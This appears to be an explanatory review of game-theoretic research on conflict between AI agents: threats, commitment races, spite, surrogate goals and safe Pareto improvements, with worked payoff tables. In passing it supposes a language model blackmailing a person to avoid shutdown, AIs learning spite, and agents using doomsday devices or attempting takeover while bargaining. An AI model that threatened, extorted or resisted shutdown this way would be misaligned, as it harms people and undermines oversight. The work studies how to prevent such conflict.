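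A rational threatener can also use the target's own strategy by committing to make threats and carry them out regardless of the target's policy, in the hope that targets will learn of this and concede. Each side wants the other to respond to its commitments while it ignores the other's. If both ignore each other's commitments, the threatener carries out the threat. The advice never to give in to threats doesn't determine which side should yield. DiGiovanni treats a decision to follow updateless decision theory as itself a commitment, so adopting the theory may be a move in the race to commit first.

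In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni expects that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall, but he finds particular arguments for this conclusion uncompelling and overconfident. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether anyone can safely assume that advanced AIs will prevent threats from being carried out, and less about whether executed threats would be common.

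A policy of ignoring threats also needs a definition of a threat. *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* argues that payoffs alone may not distinguish blackmail from trade, since someone could describe not blowing up your car as a charitable gift. One suggestion is to count only actions meant to make the target as badly off as possible. By that definition, destroying a house to build a road through it would not be a threat if going around cost slightly more. But the definition then depends on the other agent's purpose, which the agent can conceal. Getting the definition wrong is dangerous, as in Kokotajlo's example of two AIs that each see what the other considers a fair demand as bullying and refuse on principle.

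### Spite and other preferences that favour conflict

In all the cases so far, the threatener loses something by carrying out its threat. Clifton also considers agents that lose little or nothing from conflict. A spiteful agent values harm to another agent for its own sake. An unforgiving one would rather punish its opponent indefinitely than accept a settlement it dislikes. Clifton thinks agents that lose nothing at all from conflict are unlikely, but milder versions of these preferences would still make conflict more likely.

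In the threat game, very little spite would be enough to make carrying out the threat worthwhile. If the threatener gains a fraction *s* of whatever the target loses, carrying out the threat gives it 100*s* − 1 units, which is positive when *s* is above 0.01.

| Weight on the target's loss (*s*) | Threatener's payoff from executing |
|---|---|
| 0 | −1 |
| 0.005 | −0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.02 | +1 |

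At *s* = 0.005, a threatener gains from a committed threat if about 11 per cent of targets concede, compared with 20 per cent for a threatener without spite. Above 0.01, the threatener would rather carry out its threat than back down, so it no longer needs to commit to doing so. But it would also gain by hurting targets that concede, so it would need to commit to sparing them.

Training might produce such preferences by accident. Evolutionary theorists have shown how natural selection can favour spite, and Clifton suggests that AI training could create similar pressures if it rewards agents for beating their opponents. An agent that gives up 1 point to make a rival lose 3 gains 2 points relative to that rival, so training that selects for the highest relative score would favour this behaviour. One remedy is to find and remove training environments that reward spite, provided that this doesn't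 make the agents less competitive.

An AI might also learn spiteful preferences from people. Negotiators often wrongly assume that one side's gain must be the other's loss, which is called the fixed-pie error. An AI that inferred human values from people's behaviour might mistake this error for spite. This partial alignment would be particularly dangerous because the AI could care about human suffering while also wanting its opponents to lose.

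### Evidence from current AI systems

The theory shows how rational AIs could end up carrying out threats, but not how often they would. Experiments with language-model agents could help if they measured how often one system threatens another, how often the target refuses, and how often the threatener then carries out the threat even though doing so leaves it worse off. These rates correspond to *t*, 1 − *p* and *q* in the formula for expected harm to people.

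If a language model blackmailed a person, for example by threatening to reveal a secret to avoid being switched off, this would show that the model was willing to use a threat to get what it wanted. It would be weak evidence of how another AI would respond to a threat, particularly an AI that could inspect the model's commitments or make its own. Evidence that models pressure people in other ways, such as by pleading or insisting, is even less relevant because it need not involve a threat.

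In his 2026 agenda, DiGiovanni plans to test for some of the behaviour that leads to conflict. He wants to find out when current models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives, including when a user asks for such a commitment. The tests would begin with conversations, continue with negotiations between language-model agents that delegate to other agents, and then move to more elaborate settings such as Welfare Diplomacy. He thinks clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and he is unsure how much he can learn about future models from current ones.

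Such tests would reveal more about commitment races than about extortion. The 2026 experiments by Oesterheld and colleagues involve threats directly, but they test how a target with a surrogate goal responds. It is harder to test whether a threatener would follow through. A model in a fictional negotiation usually loses nothing by writing that it has carried out its threat, whereas the threatener in the theory has to accept a real loss after the target has refused.

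## From 2021: safe Pareto improvements and the first objections

A surrogate goal protects an agent that others might threaten. But two AIs that each lock in a demand for 60 per cent of a resource can ruin each other even if neither meant to extort the other. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) presents a framework that covers both kinds of conflict. Principals who delegate a game may not be able to predict how their delegates will play it, but they may still be able to change the delegates' instructions so that, however the delegates play, every principal is at least as well off as under the original instructions. Such a change is called a safe Pareto improvement, or SPI. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes this work as a more rigorous discussion of surrogate goals that is also meant to be more general.

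### The Demand Game

In the main example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert where geologists have found oil. Each chooses whether to demand the desert or refrain, and whether to raise an army or send only its leader. Aliceland chooses the row and Bobbesia the column, and Aliceland's payoff comes first.

| | Demand, army | Refrain, army | Demand, leader | Refrain, leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
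| Demand, army | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Refrain, army | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Demand, leader | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Refrain, leader | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both countries have armies and demand the desert, they fight a devastating war and get −3 each. The shorter conference version uses −5, which doesn't affect the argument. If only one country has an army, it invades the other and gets 5, while the other gets −5.

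Both armed strategies therefore strictly dominate both unarmed ones, meaning that either armed strategy gives a country a higher payoff than either unarmed one, whatever the other country does. That leaves the four outcomes in the top left of the table. Each country would like to demand the desert while the other refrains, and game theorists have no agreed answer to which of them should back down.

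The parliaments leave the decision to expert commissions, whose judgement they trust more than their own. Even brilliant commissions may misjudge each other and cause a war. A treaty could prevent this by giving each country a payoff of 1. But if Aliceland's parliament expects Bobbesia to back down, it expects a payoff of 2 and will refuse the treaty. Bobbesia's parliament may refuse for the same reason.

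Under the SPI, neither parliament has to give up its hopes. The parliaments tell their commissions not to raise an army, and to treat a clash between two unarmed demands as if it were a war, worth −3 to each side. They could make the commissions care about this by paying them accordingly.

| What the commissions do | Payoffs as the commissions count them | Countries' payoffs by default | Countries' payoffs under the SPI |
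|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same choice as before, so they should make the same demands. Each country gains 4 units whenever there would have been a war, and loses nothing otherwise. For example, if each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time, war would have broken out one time in 16, and the SPI raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. The parliaments don't need to know these probabilities or agree about them. A parliament that is certain the other side will back down expects 2 with or without the SPI.

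Each parliament has to make its instructions conditional on the other's, because if Aliceland disarmed alone, Bobbesia could send an army and get a payoff of 5. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine each side submitting a computer program that can read the other side's program. Each program plays the unarmed game if the other is analogous, and otherwise demands the desert with an army.

They prove that every SPI can come about in this way in a Nash equilibrium, where no player gains by changing only its own strategy. The proof assumes that default play gives each principal at least as much as it could get if the others tried to minimize its payoff. In the Demand Game this minimum is 0, because a country can always defend its borders and give up the desert. The proof doesn't show that each side would choose these instructions.

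### The definition and its two assumptions

Let *G* be the original game, and let *u* give each principal's payoff from every outcome. The principals can replace *G* with a game *G*′, in which the delegates may have fewer strategies and may count the outcomes differently. Π(*G*) is the outcome that results if the delegates play *G*. It is a random variable, but nobody needs to know its probabilities. *G*′ is an SPI on *G* if

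*u*(Π(*G*′)) ≥ *u*(Π(*G*)) with certainty

for every principal. Both sides of the inequality use the principals' own payoffs. A clash of leaders therefore counts as 1 for each country, even though the commissions treat it as −3. The SPI is strict if at least one principal has some chance of gaining.

"With certainty" is a demanding condition. An agreement that raises everyone's average payoff fails it if somebody might end up worse off than by default. To meet the condition without predicting how delegates will play any one game, Oesterheld and Conitzer make two assumptions about how play in one game relates to play in another:

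- **Dominated strategies.** Delegates never play a strictly dominated strategy, and deleting one from the game doesn't change how they play. Deleting one may cause another to become dominated, so the principals can repeat the step until none are left.
- **Isomorphic games.** Two games are isomorphic if relabelling the strategies and rescaling each player's payoffs turns one into the other. Rescaling means multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant. If neither game has strictly dominated strategies, delegates play them in corresponding ways.

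Oesterheld and Conitzer show that the assumptions are consistent by imagining that each delegate has a book with one page for every kind of game that has no dominated strategies. The delegate deletes the dominated strategies from its game, finds the page that matches what remains, and plays the move printed there. Such delegates satisfy both assumptions even if the printed moves are foolish.

The assumption about dominated strategies may not hold for real delegates. It becomes implausible if they can make credible commitments of their own, delegate further or play repeatedly. This is a serious restriction for AI systems, since the worry about commitment races is that they will make such commitments.

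The assumption about isomorphic games leaves out context. Schelling observed that people often coordinate on whichever option stands out, and the labels on the strategies can affect which option does. A commission might also stand firm more readily in a clash of leaders than in a real war, even if its pay is the same in both. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that the description of the game should include any context that matters. But then two games with the same payoffs may no longer count as isomorphic.

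### The main theorem and the complexity result

The main theorem uses a rule Φ that lists, for each outcome of *G*, the outcomes of *G*′ that could take its place. Φ is an outcome correspondence if Π(*G*′) is always among the outcomes that Φ lists for Π(*G*). The theorem is that *G*′ is an SPI on *G* if and only if there is an outcome correspondence that lists, for each outcome of *G*, only outcomes that are at least as good for every principal.

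The proof is short. If such a correspondence exists, whatever the delegates would have done in *G*, the result in *G*′ is at least as good for everyone. Conversely, if *G*′ is an SPI, Φ can list, for each outcome of *G*, all the outcomes of *G*′ that are at least as good. The theorem lets principals search for a correspondence instead of predicting play. In the Demand Game, they find one by deleting the unarmed strategies and matching each armed strategy with its unarmed version.

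Finding an SPI can be hard in larger games. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that deciding whether a game has a non-trivial SPI under these two assumptions is NP-complete, even with two players. For such problems, a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. The difficulty is in fitting the reduced game back into the original so that every outcome maps to one at least as good.

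The running time grows roughly as *m* to the power *l*, where *m* is the total number of strategies and *l* is the number left after deleting the dominated ones. With 100 strategies, that is about 100 million steps if four remain, which a computer can do easily, but about 10⁴⁰ steps if 20 remain.

### Surrogate goals as an approximate case

In the Demand Game, both principals have to change their instructions, whereas a target can adopt a surrogate goal on its own. Oesterheld and Conitzer call an SPI unilateral if only one principal changes anything. In their example, two people each deploy a robot, and the robots share a resource. Robot 1 can steal from the resource, and robot 2 can guard it, which slows both robots down. Stealing is always better for robot 1's owner, so by default robot 1 steals and robot 2 guards.

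Robot 1's owner can commit her robot not to steal, and robot 2 then has no reason to guard. Each robot still has to choose between two projects, and the owners can't predict these choices.

| Projects chosen by robots 1 and 2 | Owners' payoffs by default | Owners' payoffs under the SPI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2, 4 | 3, 5 |
| 1 and 2 | 1, 1 | 3, 2 |
| 2 and 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| 2 and 2 | 4, 2 | 5, 3 |

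The second owner's payoffs all rise by exactly 1, so his robot faces the same choice as before. The first owner's payoffs rise by 1 in three outcomes and by 2 in the fourth. To keep the game the same for her robot, she tells it to use the old payoffs.

A surrogate goal has a similar structure. In the threat game, suppose that nobody would make or give in to surrogate threats by default. If a surrogate goal makes the surrogate threat worth exactly as much to the threatener as the default threat, the game with surrogate threats is isomorphic to the original, and the principal no longer risks losing 100. But the surrogate threat doesn't strictly dominate the default threat, so designers would usually make the threatener lose slightly less by carrying it out, say 0.9 units instead of 1.

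The threatener's smaller loss from carrying out a surrogate threat breaks the isomorphism, because any rescaling that keeps its payoff at 0 for making no threat and at 4 for a concession must also keep it at −1 for carrying out the threat. The principal could then be worse off with the surrogate goal. If 19 per cent of targets concede, a committed default threat loses the threatener 0.05 units on average, so it makes no threats. A committed surrogate threat gains it about 0.03 units on average, so it makes threats, and the principal loses an average of 0.76 units instead of nothing. The surrogate goal may still be well worth having, but it is only approximately an SPI.

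In this simple model, the principal can get an exact SPI by also forbidding its delegate to concede to threats against people. The threatener then always loses 1 unit by committing to such a threat, so making no threat strictly dominates it. The surrogate threat can keep exactly the old payoffs. As before, this works only if the threatener notices and believes the rule.

### Token games

The SPI in the Demand Game works because the countries have unarmed strategies. Oesterheld and Conitzer also consider principals who can invent strategies that mean nothing by themselves. The delegates play a token game with these strategies and then act in the real game according to rules that the principals fixed beforehand. If the two countries had only their armed strategies, for instance, each commission could write "demand" or "refrain". If both commissions wrote "demand", both countries would refrain.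 Otherwise, each country would do what its commission wrote. With tokens, the principals can replace any outcome that leaves room for improvement, and a computer can quickly decide whether a strict SPI exists.

The guarantee of safety can rule out good agreements. In one of the paper's games, the delegates might be equally likely to reach payoffs of 4 and 0 or of 0 and 4, so each player would get 2 on average. Another outcome would give both players 3, but no SPI can replace the default with it, because the player who would have received 4 would be worse off.

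These token games still rely on delegates who treat a harmless outcome as a disaster. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) point out that proving that a delegate does this seems to require a great deal of insight into how it makes decisions. In their version, self-interested players can play the token game themselves. Anyone can check afterwards whether they followed the rules, so a contract or concern for reputation could make them comply.

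The example is a dispute between two countries over a sea passage that melting ice has made navigable. After dominated strategies are deleted, each country can claim the disputed part by announcement or with its navy. The token game turns each payoff *v* into 0.6*v* + 2.

| | Payoffs by default | Payoffs in the token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both make announcements | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| Only the first country sends its navy | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
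| Only the second country sends its navy | 0, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Both send their navies | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

Every payoff is at least as high as before, and the rescaling keeps the games isomorphic. But to produce the −4, the countries toss a coin between joint control and war, so war still follows half the time when both choose the navy token. If the rules always replaced war with joint control, self-interested players would have less to fear from choosing the navy and might choose it more often.

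A token game of this kind can't help in the Demand Game. The outcomes with payoffs (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) have to stay as they are, because neither country can gain on them without hurting the other. A rescaling that keeps 2 at 2 and 0 at 0 also keeps −3 at −3. In the threat game, the payoffs from making no threat and from a concession likewise have to stay fixed, so the target still loses 100 if the threatener carries out the threat. Protection against such threats therefore seems to require either a delegate with altered goals or some further kind of commitment.

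*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) adds several such commitments. Players might destroy some of their own payoff, pay each other, or sell a security to an outsider. Only the security would help in the Demand Game. If both countries choose "demand", they share the desert instead of fighting, and each pays 4 units to whoever holds the security. Each still ends up with −3, so the game keeps its structure. A buyer who expects both countries to choose "demand" one time in 16 would pay up to half a unit for the security, and the countries split the price.

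This requires an outsider who can't influence the game, and payments that lose no value when transferred. In the threat game, the target would also have to own something worth 100 units to it, which may be impossible if the threat is extreme suffering.

To compare the methods, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games for each size from three to nine strategies per player. Token games with payments produced larger SPIs than earlier methods, and produced them much more often. However, results from games with random payoffs are weak evidence about real conflicts, and many threats may be structured like the threat game, in which payments alone don't help.

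Players could do more if they could prove what they would have done by default. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that an SPI would then exist whenever any outcome that survives the deletion of dominated strategies leaves room for improvement. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) therefore uses a broader definition, in which any transformation of the players' strategies can be an SPI if it is guaranteed to leave every player at least as well off.

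### When people expect to be protected

Both of Oesterheld and Conitzer's assumptions concern how delegates play a game. In 2021, in work funded by the Center on Long-Term Risk, Vojta Kovarik objected that people who know about SPIs may change what they do before the game. He suggests that SPIs would work as intended if the principals had already sent out their delegates when an unexpected "Surrogate Fairy" offered to replace bad outcomes with better ones. In reality, principals who expect the offer might choose more aggressive delegates, because conflict would harm them less.

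He illustrates this with bandits who ambush a merchant's caravan. By default the bandits come armed, and the SPI is for them to come unarmed while the caravan treats them as if they were armed. The merchant's payoff comes first.

| The merchant's orders to the caravan | Bandits reject the SPI | Bandits accept the SPI |
|---|---|---|
| Give in | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Resist | −2, −2 | 9, −1 |

Whatever the merchant's orders are, both sides do better under the SPI. But a merchant who expects the bandits to accept it will order the caravan to resist, for a payoff of 9 instead of 4. The bandits will still accept, since that gives them −1 instead of −2. Without the SPI, the merchant would have given in and the bandits would have had 3.

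Few people would object if the bandits then took up farming, so Kovarik replaces them with rangers who keep the forest free of monsters and live on what the caravans pay them. If the SPI drives the rangers away, the merchant also has to stop trading. The merchant's payoff falls from 3 to 0 and the rangers' from 3 to 1, so the SPI leaves both worse off.

If principals keep the delegates that bring in the most, aggressive delegates will become more common once SPIs have made aggression less harmful to the aggressor, even if nobody plans this. But the outcome depends on the setting. If merchants could see in advance whether the bandits would accept the SPI, the bandits would do better to reject it and get 3. In a game repeated forever, both sides might adopt the SPI and get 4 each, because the bandits could go back to coming armed if the caravans started to resist.

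Tougher delegates would be especially dangerous if the protection covered only some threats. Suppose delegates refuse one threat in five, threateners carry out every refused threat, and each threat carried out does 100 units of harm. The average harm is then 20 units per threat made. An SPI that covered half of all threats would cut this average to 10, but if delegates then refused three threats in five, whether covered or not, it would rise to 30.

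Oesterheld replied that he and Conitzer knew about this problem, though he would have liked both their paper and Kovarik's critique to say more about when the assumption is realistic. He agreed that principals have to keep acting as they would without SPIs and make this credible. It would be a problem, for example, if he planned to have an AI manage his resources in 20 years and the prospect of surrogate goals changed how he trained his AI systems in the meantime. But he thought the requirement was easy enough to meet in some cases. An agent that immediately modifies itself makes all its later decisions with its new goals, and in an isolated interaction there may be no earlier decisions to distort.

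He also described two people who send lawyers to negotiate for them. The clients sign a contract to pay the lawyers based only on the payoffs in the modified game. The lawyers may fully understand the arrangement, and a client may beg his lawyer never to give in, but the lawyer earns most by playing the modified game as well as possible. Oesterheld conceded that clients might hire more aggressive lawyers because of the SPI. Kovarik thought the example might work, but suspected that people are better at picking aggressive lawyers than they realise.

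Another commenter argued that the caravan could solve the problem alone by committing to resist unarmed bandits exactly as often as it would resist if bandits always came armed. Kovarik agreed that this would meet his objection, but he could only see how to make a weaker promise, to treat armed and unarmed bandits alike. A caravan that makes the weaker promise can still decide to resist both. To keep the stronger one, an agent has to know what it would have done in a world without SPIs, which might be very different from the real world. He thought the stronger commitment was more realistic for an AI with a decisive advantage over its rivals than for people and institutions that keep choosing new delegates.

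### Choosing between improvements

A game may have several SPIs, and the principals may disagree about which to adopt. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem. Suppose the two countries could also replace war with an outcome in which Aliceland peacefully annexes the desert. Aliceland would prefer this SPI, and Bobbesia would prefer the original one.

Kovarik gives an example in which SPIs seem to make little progress. Two friends each want to be the cool guy of the evening while the other plays wingman. If one gives way, he gets 0 and the other gets 3. They get 1 each if both play wingman, and nothing if both insist on being cool. The principals can replace the outcome where both insist with a lottery over who gives way, but they then have to bargain over the odds. If their demands are incompatible, they are back in the original game.

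Oesterheld agreed that in some games selecting an SPI is as hard as selecting an outcome. In others it is much easier, because a player loses little by being accommodating. Suppose that if Aliceland annexes the desert peacefully, it gets 2 and Bobbesia gets 0. If Bobbesia accepts Aliceland's favourite SPI, it gets 0 instead of −3 when both countries demand the desert, and loses nothing in any other case. To be equally accommodating in the original game, Bobbesia would have to leave the desert to Aliceland from the start and give up any chance of getting 2.

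A player can therefore expect to gain even if it agrees to whatever SPI the others want, provided that no further SPI could improve on it. If every player is willing to do this, they need another rule for choosing an SPI, but Oesterheld and Conitzer think this is a lesser problem. In a symmetric game, a symmetric SPI may be the natural choice.

This reply is strongest where conflict is most destructive. If every available SPI prevents a loss of 100 units and the SPIs differ by only a few units, a player who holds out for a favourite risks losing 100 units to gain a few. The reply is weaker for SPIs that involve payments, because the players can then also bargain over who pays whom. In their random games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that payments tended to make the selection problem harder, and that SPIs that change the delegates' utility functions tended to make bargaining easier than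 other kinds did.

Kovarik also pointed out that the delegates still have to bargain within whatever SPI the principals adopt. For instance, the SPI in the Demand Game doesn't determine who gets the desert. Oesterheld regarded this as a limitation of SPIs rather than an objection to them, much as the smallpox vaccine's inability to cure cancer is no objection to the vaccine.

### Why people don't seem to use SPIs

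If SPIs work, we might expect people to use them already. Kovarik suggested that perhaps they do, for example when they shout at each other instead of fighting. His wild guess, as he called it, was a chance of about 75 per cent that SPIs will turn out to reformulate existing informal practices, with similar benefits and limitations. Oesterheld found this claim unclear, and thought it false if it meant that SPIs don't matter for dealings between AIs. Kovarik replied that he hadn't meant that. He expected SPIs to work better for AIs than for people, because AIs may be better at making credible commitments and being transparent to each other.

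The commenter who defended the caravan's commitment gave similar reasons why people rarely use SPIs. People find it hard to make credible commitments or to act as though they had different goals, and a single caravan that ignored unarmed bandits could end the arrangement for everyone.

Kovarik noted that the law may also prevent the use of some SPIs. Companies that agreed to avoid costly competition would often violate antitrust law, because their customers benefit from the competition. An SPI guarantees only that the players are no worse off, so it can harm people outside the game.

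Advanced AIs might also discover SPIs without human help, and Oesterheld had some sympathy for the view that researchers should instead work on the foundations of decision theory and game theory. He still thought formal work on SPIs was worthwhile, because using them well might depend on subtle features of an AI's design that people would otherwise overlook.

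## 2024 to 2026: whether each side would choose a safe Pareto improvement

An SPI leaves every side at least as well off as its original strategy would have, but that doesn't guarantee that every side will adopt it. A principal has many options besides the SPI and the default, and one of them might suit it better. Oesterheld calls this a gap in the theoretical justification for surrogate goals and SPIs.

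In the Demand Game, the SPI is better for Aliceland than the default, but Aliceland could do better still by giving its commission different instructions. Suppose the two countries have agreed to keep their armies at home, and each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time, so each country gets 1 unit on average. A clash between unarmed leaders does Aliceland no real harm, so its parliament could order its commission to demand the desert every time. Aliceland would then get 2 whenever Bobbesia refrained and 1 whenever Bobbesia demanded, an average of 1.75.

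Bobbesia can guard against this if it can read Aliceland's instructions and disarms only when it approves of them. The countries then have to agree on which instructions are acceptable, and either might hold out for something better than the SPI. DiGiovanni's 2026 agenda makes the more general point that Oesterheld and Conitzer's guarantee compares the SPI with how delegates would play the true game, but not with how they would play every other game the principals could give them.

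One way to close the gap is to find a change that improves any strategy. A side that thought of a better strategy than its default could then apply the change to that strategy too. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Nicolas Macé attempt this in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*. Oesterheld has suggested relying on the order of decisions instead. An agent that adopts a surrogate goal before making its other commitments already cares about surrogate threats when it makes those commitments.

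### Why transparent programs can still clash

In the 2024 model, both sides submit computer programs simultaneously, and each program reads the other's code before acting. Each side assigns probabilities, which can be badly wrong, to the programs the other might submit, and chooses its own program to maximize its expected payoff. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's model, by contrast, the principals may have no idea how their delegates will play.

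The paper's example is a meeting that two AI assistants have to schedule for their principals.

| Slots the assistants choose | Principal 1 | Principal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Both choose slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Both choose slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Different slots | 0 | 0 |

An assistant's program might ask for its principal's favourite slot but give way to any program that always insists on the other principal's favourite. If each principal thinks the other has probably submitted a program that gives way, each does best to submit one that always insists on their own favourite. The two programs then choose different slots and the meeting never happens. Each program can read the other's code, but neither has instructions for handling a clash.

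### A renegotiation program, line by line

A renegotiation program adds such an instruction. It contains a default program, which is whatever the side would have submitted anyway, and a rule that proposes a replacement for bad outcomes. The replacement must leave both sides at least as well off. The program works as follows:

1. Read the other side's code and check whether it is a renegotiation program too.
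2. If it is, work out what would happen if the two default programs played each other.
3. Look up the replacement that each side's rule proposes for that outcome.
4. If the two proposals are the same, carry out this side's part.
5. If they differ, do what the default program would have done against the other default.
6. If the other program doesn't renegotiate at all, run the default program against it.

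DiGiovanni illustrates this with two agents bargaining over the values of a successor AI. Agent A's default is to demand 50 per cent of the influence over those values, whatever happens. Agent B's default is to demand 80 per cent and trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. Both also propose that if bargaining fails, each may try to take over, but without using doomsday devices.

A's program reads B's code and finds that B renegotiates. It calculates that demands for 50 and 80 per cent are incompatible, so the defaults would end with B triggering the device. It then checks that the two proposals match and attempts a takeover. B's program goes through the same steps and does not trigger the device. Neither agent has lowered its demand, and the result may still be a violent struggle, but it is less bad for both than the default outcome.

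To see why A would add the proposal, suppose the device would make each agent lose 100 units, and a takeover attempt without the device is worth 20 units to each on average.

| What B submits | A's payoff with its default alone | A's payoff with renegotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Its default alone | −100 | −100 |
| Renegotiation with a different proposal | −100 | −100 |
| Renegotiation with the same proposal | −100 | 20 |

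Adding the proposal never hurts A and sometimes helps, so A doesn't need to know how likely each row is. The same comparison works for any other default A might have chosen, which is how the paper tries to close Oesterheld's gap. The argument assumes that B's program won't treat A worse merely because A is willing to renegotiate, and that agents choose to renegotiate when they expect to do equally well either way.

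The replacement could also be a war simulated on a computer, with both sides honouring the result. In Fearon's example, a real war over $100 is worth $30 to each state. A simulated war with the same odds would be worth $50 to each, because neither would pay for the fighting. DiGiovanni mentions single combat between champions and counting coup as historical precedents. In counting coup, Plains Indian warriors won honour by touching an enemy instead of killing him. He plans to discuss how these cases differ from bargaining between AIs. One difference is that a losing army could decide to fight on, whereas the programs in the 2024 model can't break their agreements.

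### A floor under both sides

The simple program fails if the proposals differ. If A proposed an equal split and B proposed a lottery that favours B, they would face the doomsday device again. This is the SPI selection problem again. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé partly solve it by letting each program announce a set of acceptable replacements. If the sets overlap, a rule fixed in advance picks an outcome from the overlap, chosen so that no other outcome there is better for both sides.

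Their theorem concerns efficient outcomes, meaning those in which neither side can gain unless the other loses. Each side's floor is its payoff in the efficient outcome it likes least. They prove that, under certain assumptions, each side will be willing to use a program that guarantees both sides at least their floors.

In the doomsday example, suppose each percentage point of influence is worth 1 unit and the agents could split the influence in any way or leave some unused. Every full split is efficient, including those in which one agent gets everything, so each agent's floor is 0. If their programs would otherwise leave each agent at −100, A adds to its acceptable set every outcome in which B gets exactly 0 and A gets anything from 0 to 100. B does the reverse. The only outcome both add is 0 for each, so the agents can fall back on it if they agree on nothing else. For instance, both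 could give up on the successor, and B would leave the device alone.

DiGiovanni describes this as leaving no agent worse off than if it had fully conceded to the other's demands. Full concession here means that B takes everything, so the theorem guarantees A only what it would have in that case, even though A could have kept 20 per cent by accepting B's actual demand.

The outcomes a program adds must depend on the other program. Suppose that against one version of B, the sets would have overlapped at an outcome worth 30 to A and −10 to B. If A always accepted an outcome worth 0 to each, the rule might pick that instead, and A would lose 30 units. So against this version of B, A adds only outcomes that bring B up to 0 and leave A with at least 30.

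The agents also need the same rule for picking from the overlap. The paper argues that this doesn't create another bargaining problem, because a side that dislikes the rule can change its acceptable set to get the result its preferred rule would have produced.

The theorem guarantees little above the floor, even if the agents renegotiate many times. Suppose two agents are dividing 100 units, and each expects the other to offer it nearly everything by the tenth round. Each has reason to make only tiny offers, such as a tenth of a unit per round. Both are better off after every round, but after ten rounds each has 1 unit and they have wasted the other 98. This may be acceptable to someone worried about extreme suffering, since the floor rules out the disaster.

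### Why the fallback can't be more generous

If A wants to avoid disaster, it might seem natural for it to offer B a better fallback than 0. But a generous fallback would reward B for refusing to compromise. Suppose B can have 50 units for certain or insist on 80, which A accepts with probability *p*. If A refuses, B gets the fallback *f*. Insisting is better for B when

80*p* + *f*(1 − *p*) > 50.

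| What B gets if bargaining fails (*f*) | Chance that A accepts (*p*) needed for B to insist on 80 |
|---|---|
| −100, the doomsday device | More than 83% |
| 0, the floor | More than 62.5% |
| 40 | More than 25% |

With a fallback of 40, B would insist on 80 even if A usually refused. If B's fallback is only its floor, it gets no more from failed bargaining than from giving A everything, so it has little reason to want the talks to fail. B could also exploit a higher fallback during the renegotiation. If A's acceptable set included outcomes that gave B 40 units, B could remove every outcome worse for itself from its own set, leaving A no better option. B has no such reason to trim its set if the outcomes A adds only bring B up to its floor.

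The table also shows that even the floor makes B bolder than the device would. The limit on the fallback removes much of the incentive to be aggressive, and the theorem needs assumptions about beliefs to deal with the rest.

### What the agents must believe and be able to check

The main belief is that nobody will punish an agent for offering the fallback. If A enlarges its acceptable set, it must be certain that B won't respond by bargaining harder. DiGiovanni explains why this belief might be reasonable. Suppose A makes the offer only to agents that don't bargain harder against users of SPIs. If B bargained harder, it would lose the fallback that made bargaining harder safe, so A shouldn't expect B to do so.

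But the 2024 program doesn't contain that condition. Lukas Finnveden pointed out that it offers the fallback to any agent that uses the same general kind of program, however stubbornly that agent renegotiates. B could therefore refuse every outcome except its favourites and still be safe from disaster. The obvious repair is to make the offer conditional. DiGiovanni thinks this looks straightforward but says it still needs to be formally confirmed to work.

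Another objection is that agents may not respond to the details of each other's programs. An agent might worry that a rival could exploit it for studying the rival closely, as in a commitment race, and so set its demands by a crude test, such as whether the rival uses SPIs. An agent that had opted out of SPIs could then decide to be tougher on everyone who used them, however carefully A had worded its offer.

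The 2024 paper describes its belief assumptions as mild. The researchers' online summary originally did too, but in July 2026 they revised it to call the assumptions arguably strong. The theorem still follows from its premises, but the revision gives less reason to expect that real agents would satisfy them. The theorem is best read as a proof that self-interested agents could all want an SPI, and as much weaker evidence that they would.

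The model also assumes that each agent knows the other's payoffs and can verify how the other's program would have responded to different programs. Without that verification, A couldn't tell whether B had raised its demands because A was willing to renegotiate. Code that a person can read line by line might allow such checks, but large neural networks are far harder to interpret. DiGiovanni asks whether a surrogate goal could make verification easier. If A gave its delegate a surrogate goal and left all the bargaining to it, B might only need to verify the change of goal.

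Finally, the model assumes that agents commit independently. A real agent might commit early and announce its commitment to influence the others. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work in which the core argument doesn't seem to depend on this assumption, but he wants to check this more carefully because moving first could change each side's incentives.

### Higher demands when conflict is cheaper

Kovarik's objection, that people who expect an SPI may bargain more aggressively from the start, applies here too. Economists call this moral hazard, as when insured people take less care to avoid accidents.

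In the threat game, the target's floor is −4, its payoff from conceding, and the threatener's is 0. One possible fallback at these floors is for the target to destroy 4 units of its own resources while the threatener does nothing. The target would lose 4 instead of 100, and the threatener would avoid its loss of 1. But the target would lose 4 whether it conceded or refused, so it could refuse every time without losing more, and the threatener would never gain anything. A threatener that foresaw this would reject the arrangement and keep its original threat.

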